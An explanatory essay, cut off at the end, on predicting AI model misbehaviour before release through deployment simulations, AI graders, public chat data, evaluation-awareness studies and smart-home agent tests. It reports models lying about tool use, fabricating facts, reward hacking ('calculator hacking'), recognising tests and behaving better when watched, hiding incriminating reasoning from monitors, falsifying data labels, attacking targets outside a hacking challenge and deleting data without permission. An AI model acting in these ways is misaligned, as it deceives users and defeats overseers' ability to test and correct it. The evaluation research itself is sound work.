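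Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a train time and then asked whether it had looked the time up. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 receives the whole conversation, including GPT-5.2's earlier answer, and replies to the last question. The user never sees this reply, so the simulation can't show what the user would have written next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

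The study covers four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the 20 categories are mostly content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, enterprise accounts and OpenAI's own staff. They also left out Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and traffic from outside software that connects to the models. The context of use is therefore fairly narrow. The forecasts may not hold for a lawyer who uploads a contract, or for someone who picks a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive.

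### Forecasts frozen before anyone saw the outcomes

GPT-5.4 was the real test, because the researchers analysed the other releases after the fact. On 6 March 2026, before the release, they registered their hypotheses, scoring rules and first forecasts. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

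This is stricter than the liver-chip study, whose researchers already knew which drugs were toxic when they chose a cut-off. But forecasts revised about six weeks after a release could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The "previous rate" method assumes each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the last model. The other method uses Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each kind of prohibited content the test covers, the researchers fitted a line on a log scale relating three earlier models' test results to their real failure rates, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a forecast.

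The researchers scored each forecast with a standard penalty for probabilities. If the forecast rate is *p*, and *K* of *N* real replies contain the misbehaviour, the penalty is −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*. Lower is better, and on average the true rate gives the lowest penalty. To check whether the simulation's advantage could be luck, they reversed the sign of the difference in penalty for every possible combination of the nine categories. Of the 512 combinations, 24 gave the simulation an average advantage at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

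| Version of the analysis | p-value against previous rates (20 categories) | p-value against Challenging Prompts (9 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts revised after the release, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, with errors in the comparison methods corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers made both corrections in the last row after seeing the outcomes, and both made their own method look worse. One fixed a typing error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis. The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either simple method.

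Even the simulation's win over Challenging Prompts, on six of nine categories, is modest. Challenging Prompts bases its forecast on a line through only three points, which makes it shaky. For help with non-violent crime, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the simulation predicted 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4.

Reusing GPT-5.2's rates was harder to beat, mainly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. That average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would have given the simulation the lower average, while leaving out lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

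### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The table gives seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
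| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive forecast is for lying about tools, which became three times as common. The simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer who relied on the previous rate would not have expected the increase.

The forecast for emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, is more worrying. The simulation predicted a slight fall in the rate of these replies, but the rate rose two and a half times. The forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 content categories, and underestimates are the more dangerous errors in a safety test.

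Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates (20 categories for each of three releases), Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others whichever model people use, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's category rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods are typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

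The simulation did better at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a Challenging Prompts result existed for comparison. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven.

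The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% figure but omits that it covers only the larger changes. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and Challenging Prompts was right in 16 (59%).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) defends the focus on larger changes by arguing that they matter most for assessing risk. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. This focus also guarantees a poor result for the previous-rate method, which always predicts no change.

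Before releasing a model, a developer has to rely on forecasts of its failure rates. In eight categories, the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. This test is harder than the paper's, which compares two simulations, so errors common to both tend to cancel out.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

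Calculator hacking began with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but isn't what its developers wanted. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found the behaviour, which is a real success, although they ran the audit after the fact.

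The same behaviour then produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but the actual rate was 35.2. A developer with a limit of five per 100,000 would have released the model, and the behaviour would have occurred at seven times the limit. Animal tests gave fialuridine a similar false clearance, with far worse consequences.

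To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers ran another simulation after the release. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, which gives three rates to compare:

- *F*, the forecast, from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations
- *R*, the rate from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations
- *A*, the actual rate after release

The total error is then *F/A* = (*F/R*) × (*R/A*). *R* and *A* involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any gap between them must come from the simulated environment or from chance. The gap between *F* and *R* comes from changes in what people ask and in the earlier replies that the model sees.

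The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low (21 divided by 2.5). The comparison isolates a cause, much as adding the enzyme TMPRSS2 to monkey cells did for hydroxychloroquine, but it does not show which part of the environment was at fault. Williams and colleagues suspect the software that generated the simulated replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since changed it.

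They treat this as encouraging, because improving a simulation is easier than predicting what users will ask. It is encouraging for releases like these, in which each model replaced a similar one in the same product. But a model with a major new ability could attract new uses that rarely appear in old conversations.

In the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with a single model than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. Replaying only the latest conversations may still be better than sampling from a longer period, which is what the researchers did.

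### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A simulation can't measure a failure that never occurs in it. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). For a 95% chance, researchers would need to simulate about 30 million conversations.

Such a failure would still happen about ten times in every 100 million conversations, which may be tolerable for a rude reply but not for useful help with a biological weapon. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for rarer dangers.

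The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection limit. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice anything occurring at least ten times in the sample. In 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, a behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, so if the assumption holds, the researchers could rule out new misbehaviours above roughly that rate. The evidence for the assumption is thin, consisting of one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

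Researchers could look for rare failures by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure happens only in conversations about chemistry, which make up 1% of the total. A million of those conversations would contain ten failures on average, and multiplying the observed rate by 0.01 would give the rate for all conversations. This works only if researchers already know which kinds of conversations are likely to produce the failure.

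### An AI grader on both sides of the comparison

The liver-chip study used outcomes from patients, but in OpenAI's study an AI model graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. If the forecast matches the outcome, the grader flagged both sets of replies at the same rate, but it could be wrong about both. For example, if the grader misses half of all failures, the forecast and the measured rate could both be ten per 100,000 when the true rate is 20.

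When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they can when testing for toxic drugs. A grader that passes 99.99% of harmless replies still wrongly flags ten in every 100,000. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms for fabricated facts, one of the categories that most affected the comparison with previous rates.

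Many of the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For instance, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was untrue. If a later model wrote less revealing reasoning, the grader would flag fewer replies both before and after release, so the forecast could look accurate even if the model had become less honest.

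This risk has since become more concrete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's shift towards measuring failures in ordinary use, but calls judging misalignment from a model's reasoning "definitely not a long term plan". The worry is that developers who rely on this evidence will end up with models that hide it. Looking for incriminating reasoning may also miss other forms of misaligned behaviour.

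### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the study. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

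Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the graders could not see the models' reasoning, which companies usually keep private, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that rise could be due to chance.

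Individual forecasts can be off by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outside auditor estimates five cases per 100,000, the real rate could easily be from about 0.5 to 55. The auditor can use such an estimate to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to establish that a model meets a limit of ten per 100,000.

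WildChat did worst on misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. But WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which nobody could have seen in 2023, at close to its real rate. Old conversations can evidently reveal a new model's misbehaviour if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

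Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and had GPT-5.4 look for misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97).

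This agreement is surprising, since WildChat contains mostly everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may partly measure a model's general quality, such as how often it makes things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Switching judges barely changed the ranking, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model.

The main obstacle for an outside auditor is checking the forecasts. OpenAI could measure the accuracy of forecasts based on WildChat only because it had the real rates. No such check exists for other companies' models, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because its conversations are with older ChatGPT models. Other developers could test how well WildChat works for their models by running the same comparison on their own private data and publishing the forecast errors.

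### Later forecasts

OpenAI has kept using the method. In April 2026, the company called it "still experimental" and warned that some of its estimates for GPT-5.5 had significant biases. By July, the company had more confidence in it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, will produce prohibited sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5 and bad mental-health replies about 40% less often. The simulation contained no calculator hacking.

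For these forecasts, OpenAI simulated both models and compared the results, which removes errors that affect both simulations equally. It also measured the environment's accuracy before the release by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check would probably have exposed a problem like the one behind the calculator-hacking forecast if the problem also affected the older model.

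However, OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once. It treated a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, so in a list of 20 unchanged categories, up to two on average would appear to have changed.

The GPT-5.6 card gives no score for the GPT-5.5 forecasts. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since April that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates, and it promised to make such comparisons possible in future. Improving a test is sensible, but if a developer replaces the test before scoring its forecasts, the published error rates always describe an older version. OpenAI could have avoided this by running the old version until the real rates were known, though that would have taken extra resources.

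OpenAI also applies the method to its employees' use of coding agents, with a second AI model simulating the tools' responses. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. In September, it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI cautions that these figures are a better guide to risks inside the company than to Astra's safety among the public, who use it differently.

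## When an AI model recognises the test

Organoids and chips can mislead researchers in many ways, but they can't recognise that they are being tested. If an AI model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, researchers could record its behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what it will do for users.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

"Evaluation awareness" can refer to a model's ability to tell tests from real use, to a statement in its reasoning that it is being tested, or to a change in its behaviour because it has classified the situation as a test. The evidence for each is different.

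During one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest about it (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The remark shows that the model recognised the test, but not whether it would have answered differently in real use. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, or be able to identify tests when asked but not consider the question while it works.

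OpenAI's researchers also track a broader behaviour they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out that a model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. A model that follows a user's instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is a problem in real use as well.

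### What GPT-5.2 could detect

Williams and colleagues measured all of these except the change in behaviour. They compared GPT-5.2's real conversations to its transcripts from traditional tests, which included impossible coding tasks, a mathematics contest and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. Some of these tests checked alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and others measured ability.

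| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The detector in the first row was also GPT-5.2, but in a fresh session. The researchers gave it the finished transcript and asked it directly whether this was a test. The figures near 100% therefore show that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, but they don't show that it considered whether it was being tested while doing the tasks.

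Most of the tests were easy to spot. The detector's reasoning suggests it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, which would probably help a human reader recognise the tests too. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

In the alignment tests, the detector recognised nearly every transcript as a test, but GPT-5.2 stated its awareness of being tested in at most 27% of them. In the rest, it may never have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognised the test without writing this down. Readers can't tell which from the transcripts, and much of the argument about clean test results depends on which is more common.

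### Stated awareness in newer models

A model can become more likely to say it is being tested without anyone training it to do so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stage of OpenAI's o3 training that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in ability tests. The broader rise in metagaming also occurred in a test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

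Later models more often state that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found stated awareness of testing in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested about 29% of the time in a behavioural audit. That audit differed from Apollo's tests, so the figures can't be used to compare the two companies' models.

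According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so interprets similar scores as a sign of decline. This worry is reasonable, but it assumes that the extra awareness improved the newer model's scores.

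### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A correlation between test awareness and good behaviour would not show that awareness changes behaviour, because an artificial-looking scenario might be easier to recognise as a test and also offer less incentive to misbehave. To find out, researchers have to change the model's awareness and keep everything else the same.

Researchers can study how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by editing its written reasoning. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3 in 2025. The model took fewer covert actions when it recognised an alignment test in its reasoning than when it did not.

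Another way, called activation steering, is to alter the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. Researchers find a direction *v* in these numbers that distinguishes test-like prompts from ordinary ones. While the model runs, they add λ*v* to its internal state *h*. A positive λ makes the state more test-like, and a negative λ makes it less so.

Anthropic used this kind of intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress internal signs of awareness of being tested during alignment tests. According to the model's 2025 system card, it then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, but it still appeared somewhat less likely to misbehave overall than earlier Anthropic models. Awareness therefore seems to explain part of the model's good results, but probably not all of its improvement.

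The largest effect comes from a model that researchers had trained to react to signs of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measures how often this model produces a "marker", an output that reveals the reaction. Adding a line to the model's instructions saying the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero on every dataset. A line saying the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. These results show that a researcher can switch off such a reaction, but not how many ordinary models have one.

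Steering worked less well than written instructions in that experiment. So if steering doesn't change a model's behaviour in another study, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises the test, or the steering may have failed to remove its awareness.

Steering can also affect more than a model's awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering models in the test-like direction made them state their awareness more often, by varying amounts. Stronger steering could damage their general performance, and one model, Qwen3-32B, returned empty replies at some settings. An empty reply contains no misbehaviour, so a careless evaluator could score it as safe when the steering had actually broken the model.

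Even weak steering may affect several traits at once. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compares steering a small OpenAI model with features linked to scheming and with features linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount. If these traits overlap inside a model, suppressing its evaluation awareness might also make it less eager to please or less suspicious of odd requests, and either change could alter its behaviour. Researchers can check for this by steering with the same strength in random directions and by testing the steered model on ordinary tasks.

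Incentives can also affect how often a model reasons about being evaluated. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told o3 that a high score would stop its deployment. Over training, such reasoning became more common in this version, but not in an otherwise similar version where a low score would stop deployment. A model may therefore show little awareness of being tested when nothing is at stake and much more when the result has consequences for it.

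### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs. If it misbehaves at a rate *r* in those runs and *u* in the others, the rate that researchers observe is

*m* = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so *r* is zero and *u* = *m*/(1 − *a*). The rate in unrecognised runs, the better guide to real use, is then 1/(1 − *a*) times the observed rate.

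One of Apollo's results shows how much the worst-case rate depends on *a*. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Apollo's awareness figures combine all its tests, but suppose Astra recognised half of these runs as tests. The worst-case rate would be 0.34%, which is still low. If it recognised 99% of them, as the detector did with GPT-5.2's transcripts, the worst-case rate would be 17%. With stated awareness of 50%, the worst-case rate is therefore only double the measured rate, so the larger danger is that the model recognises tests without writing it down.

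A result with no failures is even weaker evidence. If a model passes all 300 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate extends up to about 1.2%. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognised all but three of the runs, only those three show how it behaves otherwise. The interval then extends to 71%. The liver chip's specificity was similarly uncertain because only three harmless drugs were used to estimate it.

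Apollo similarly did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model showed high awareness of being tested and the testing period was short. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about tests of ability, warning that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

### Reasons not to discard the tests

The worst case assumes that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, but o3 often misbehaved in tests, whatever it believed about them. Before its safety training, o3 reasoned about oversight in 54.9% of runs of a test that tempted it to falsify records, and misbehaved in 95.2% of them. In the test where a high score would stop deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% before safety training to 54.5% in the finished model, while misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

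The record-falsification test also shows how hard such figures are to interpret. In the finished o3, metagaming had fallen to 2.7% and misbehaviour to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. They were still working on a way to tell which had happened.

OpenAI checked whether Astra did well in a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding work because it recognised the test. Across all tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers excluded every task in which either model had said it was being tested, Astra received about 57% fewer, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement. But this check can't exclude tasks that Astra recognised as tests without saying so, and the remaining tasks may differ from the excluded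 ones in other ways.

Tests that a model recognises can still uncover failures. AISI, the British government institute, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 runs. Developers should not ignore a result like this just because the model might have noticed the simulation.

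Astra often reasoned that its environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. However, AISI notes that in actual security incidents, other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. A model is dangerous if it behaves carelessly whenever it suspects a test and its suspicions are sometimes wrong. AISI was running further experiments to find out how much Astra's beliefs about being in a simulation affected its actions.

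Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulation, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. In traditional tests, the detector's rate was off by a factor of about 18.

This advantage may be smaller with newer models. In the simulated coding work, Astra stated that it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI cautions that the comparison is rough because several models produced those records. Metagaming, however, was almost equally common in the simulation and in real use.

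Developers still need invented scenarios to test for rare, serious failures, which limits how realistic their tests can be. A test for sabotage, for example, has to give the model an opportunity to commit it, and that opportunity may itself look suspicious. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that try to provoke failures.

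### What blinding can and cannot do

Doctors and medical researchers have long dealt with people who know they are being studied. Some patients' blood pressure rises in a doctor's surgery, so doctors may ask them to wear a monitor at home. Patients also take their medicine more reliably around an appointment. In 1990, Cramer and colleagues used pill bottles that recorded each opening and found that patients took nearly 90% of their doses in the days around a visit, but only about two-thirds a month later. People who expect a treatment to help may also report feeling better after taking a pill with no active ingredient, a form of the placebo effect.

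Drug trials control for patients' expectations by blinding. Patients know they are in a trial, because they have to agree to it, but not whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. Expectation still affects both groups, but roughly equally. If the drug's true effect is *d* and the effect of expecting treatment is *e*, the treated group improves by *d* + *e* and the placebo group by *e*, so subtracting the second from the first leaves *d*.

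AI developers get some of the same benefit when they run two models through the same test. If awareness improves both scores equally, the difference between them is still meaningful, even though both scores are too good. But this fails when one model is more aware than the other, as Astra was in the coding simulation. Drug trials have a similar problem when a drug causes noticeable side effects, because patients can guess they are not on the placebo.

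A developer who needs to know how often a model will misbehave in use also needs more than a comparison between models. The developer has to hide the test itself, which goes further than blinding in a drug trial. A home blood-pressure monitor is a closer parallel because it measures blood pressure in the patient's normal surroundings.

Researchers can also blind themselves, as the liver-chip team did with coded samples and OpenAI did with its revised GPT-5.4 forecasts. Organoid tests need no other kind of blinding, but blinding the researchers does not stop an AI model from recognising the test.

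Some drug trials check their blinding by asking participants to guess which treatment they received. OpenAI checks its coding simulations in a similar way. A judge model compares two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and has to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfectly realistic, the judge would choose the simulated ending half the time. Williams and colleagues raised that share from 11.6% to 49.5% by giving the simulator more information about the original work. In the later comparison for Astra, the share was 42.6%.

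The 49.5% is impressive, but the researchers had adjusted both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. In the Astra comparison, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model than Astra, so the simulation could still contain clues that Sol misses and Astra detects. In a drug trial, by contrast, the participants themselves guess which treatment they received.

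## AI agents in simulated tools, simulated homes and on live websites

A chatbot's reply is only text, so researchers can generate a million replies to old conversations without affecting anyone. An AI agent acts on other systems, for example by editing files, filling in web forms or switching off a heater, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Williams and colleagues point out that a single coding session can involve hundreds of such steps.

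To replay a session faithfully, researchers would have to restore every file, account and web page to its state at the time, which is often impractical. They could connect the unreleased model to the real systems instead, but then the damage they want to forecast could happen during the test.

### Checking a smart-home simulator with a camera

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents that pass a test in a simulated home also pass in a real one. The researchers ran matching tasks in SimuHome, a simulator for testing smart-home agents, and in a home whose lights ran on the control software Home Assistant. They used a camera to check the real lights, so they did not have to rely on the software's report of what had happened.

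In the main set of 240 light trials, the commands came from a fixed plan, so any difference came from the surroundings rather than an agent's choices. All 240 passed in the simulator, but in the real home the results depended on how success was defined.

| Meaning of success | What has to be true | Real failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The change has registered by the time the command returns as finished | 240 |
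| Reported state | After a set delay, the software lists the light as on or off, as requested | 20 |
| Observable effect | After a set delay, the camera shows the light on or off, as requested | 42 |
| Settled outcome | The light ends up as requested once it has had time to respond | 0 |

In all 42 failures on camera, the light had not yet gone off when the researchers checked, up to a quarter of a second after the command. In a pilot with a delay of a tenth of a second, the simulator counted five commands to turn a light off as successful, but the camera showed the light still on each time. The home's software usually agreed with the simulator, so an agent relying on that software would have wrongly concluded that the room was dark.

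Zhan and colleagues used lamps because a lamp that goes off slightly late does no harm. They are more concerned about devices such as a heater on a smart plug, where the software's report may be the only evidence that the heater is off. The timing of the check can also change an agent's score. In SimuHome's published tests, waiting three seconds before checking raised one agent's success rate with lights from 44% to 62%.

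The researchers' main measure is false clearance risk, the probability that the real trial fails given that the simulated one passed:

FCR = P(target fails | proxy passes)

For the camera check, the false clearance risk is 42/240, or 17.5%. This differs from sensitivity because it counts only cases that the proxy passed. The 1.7% chance that a drug was toxic after passing the liver chip, in the earlier example, was also a false clearance risk. SimuHome's sensitivity to the delayed lights was zero because it passed all of them.

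The 17.5% depends on the delays the researchers chose. If they had checked only after the lights settled, the figure would have been zero. Zhan and colleagues therefore tie each value to the exact scenarios, delay, devices and camera used, and say that changing any of these requires a new measurement. This is a strict version of what drug regulators call a context of use.

### Missing evidence and a second simulator

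Each check in SimVerity ends in a pass, a fail or an abstention. The researchers abstain if a record is missing or the camera can't be trusted. They use the camera's evidence only if the difference in brightness between "on" and "off" is at least 20 times the typical variation between frames. They needed this rule because of daylight, and they threw out two early sessions, one because the camera could not separate the lights at dusk and the other because midday sun washed out the contrast.

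Suppose a camera gives a clear view of 60 lights out of 100, and three of the 60 fail. Counting the unseen lights as passes would give a failure rate of 3%, and leaving them out would give 5%. But if the unseen lights behaved differently from the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. Reporting the 40 unseen lights as abstentions lets readers see this uncertainty and notice when a tester gets a good score by dropping the difficult cases.

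Abstentions also explain an apparent improvement from a second simulator, S5-HES. Zhan and colleagues compared both simulators with the stored outcomes of 160 real trials. S5-HES updates only every 0.1 seconds, so it abstained on the 40 trials with a 0.05-second delay. The two simulators gave the same results on the other 120 trials, and both passed 21 that had failed on camera.

Requiring a pass from both simulators would have lowered the false clearance risk on camera from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120), but would have given no verdict on a quarter of the trials. For reported state, SimuHome had 20 false clearances and S5-HES had none, but all 20 were among the 40 trials S5-HES had skipped. Agreement between the simulators added no evidence, presumably because both leave out the time a real lamp takes to respond.

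### Predicting which passes will fail

The failures followed a pattern, so the researchers tried to predict them. They estimated the risk that a pass in simulation would fail in the home, for each combination of check type, direction (on or off) and route by which a command reaches a device. If *k* of *n* passes had failed, the estimate was (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which keeps a small sample with no failures from implying zero risk. Without changing the estimates, they then tested them on a route they had not yet measured physically, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The passes on this route came from Home Assistant running virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

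The estimates beat a cruder forecast, which used only the route and the delay, in all 11 test sessions, but the evidence is limited. Six of the last eight sessions, all held on one day with curtains controlling the light, produced identical results. In seven of those eight, a simple table of each device's past delays predicted failures better than the estimates did. Zhan and colleagues suggest, but have not established, that such a table works best under stable conditions and that their method may cope better when conditions change.

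The researchers also let an AI agent choose the actions. In 32 trials, the lights failed the camera check 12 times but always settled correctly. A second agent, built differently, took the planned action in only 23 of 32 trials. If an agent takes different actions in the simulator and the home, a paired test has no matching pair to compare.

All the evidence on prediction comes from a few lights and door sensors in one home, mostly with delays of less than a second. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no false clearances for reported or settled state, because the software there waited for a device to confirm a change before recording it. The cameras at those sites were too slow to use for the shortest delays. Delays can also be much longer than a second. In the main home, the software kept listing a television as off for at least about 160 seconds after someone switched it on by other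 means. The study's method for measuring false clearance is sound, but its results don't show how common the problem is in other homes, let alone for agents that handle email or money.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

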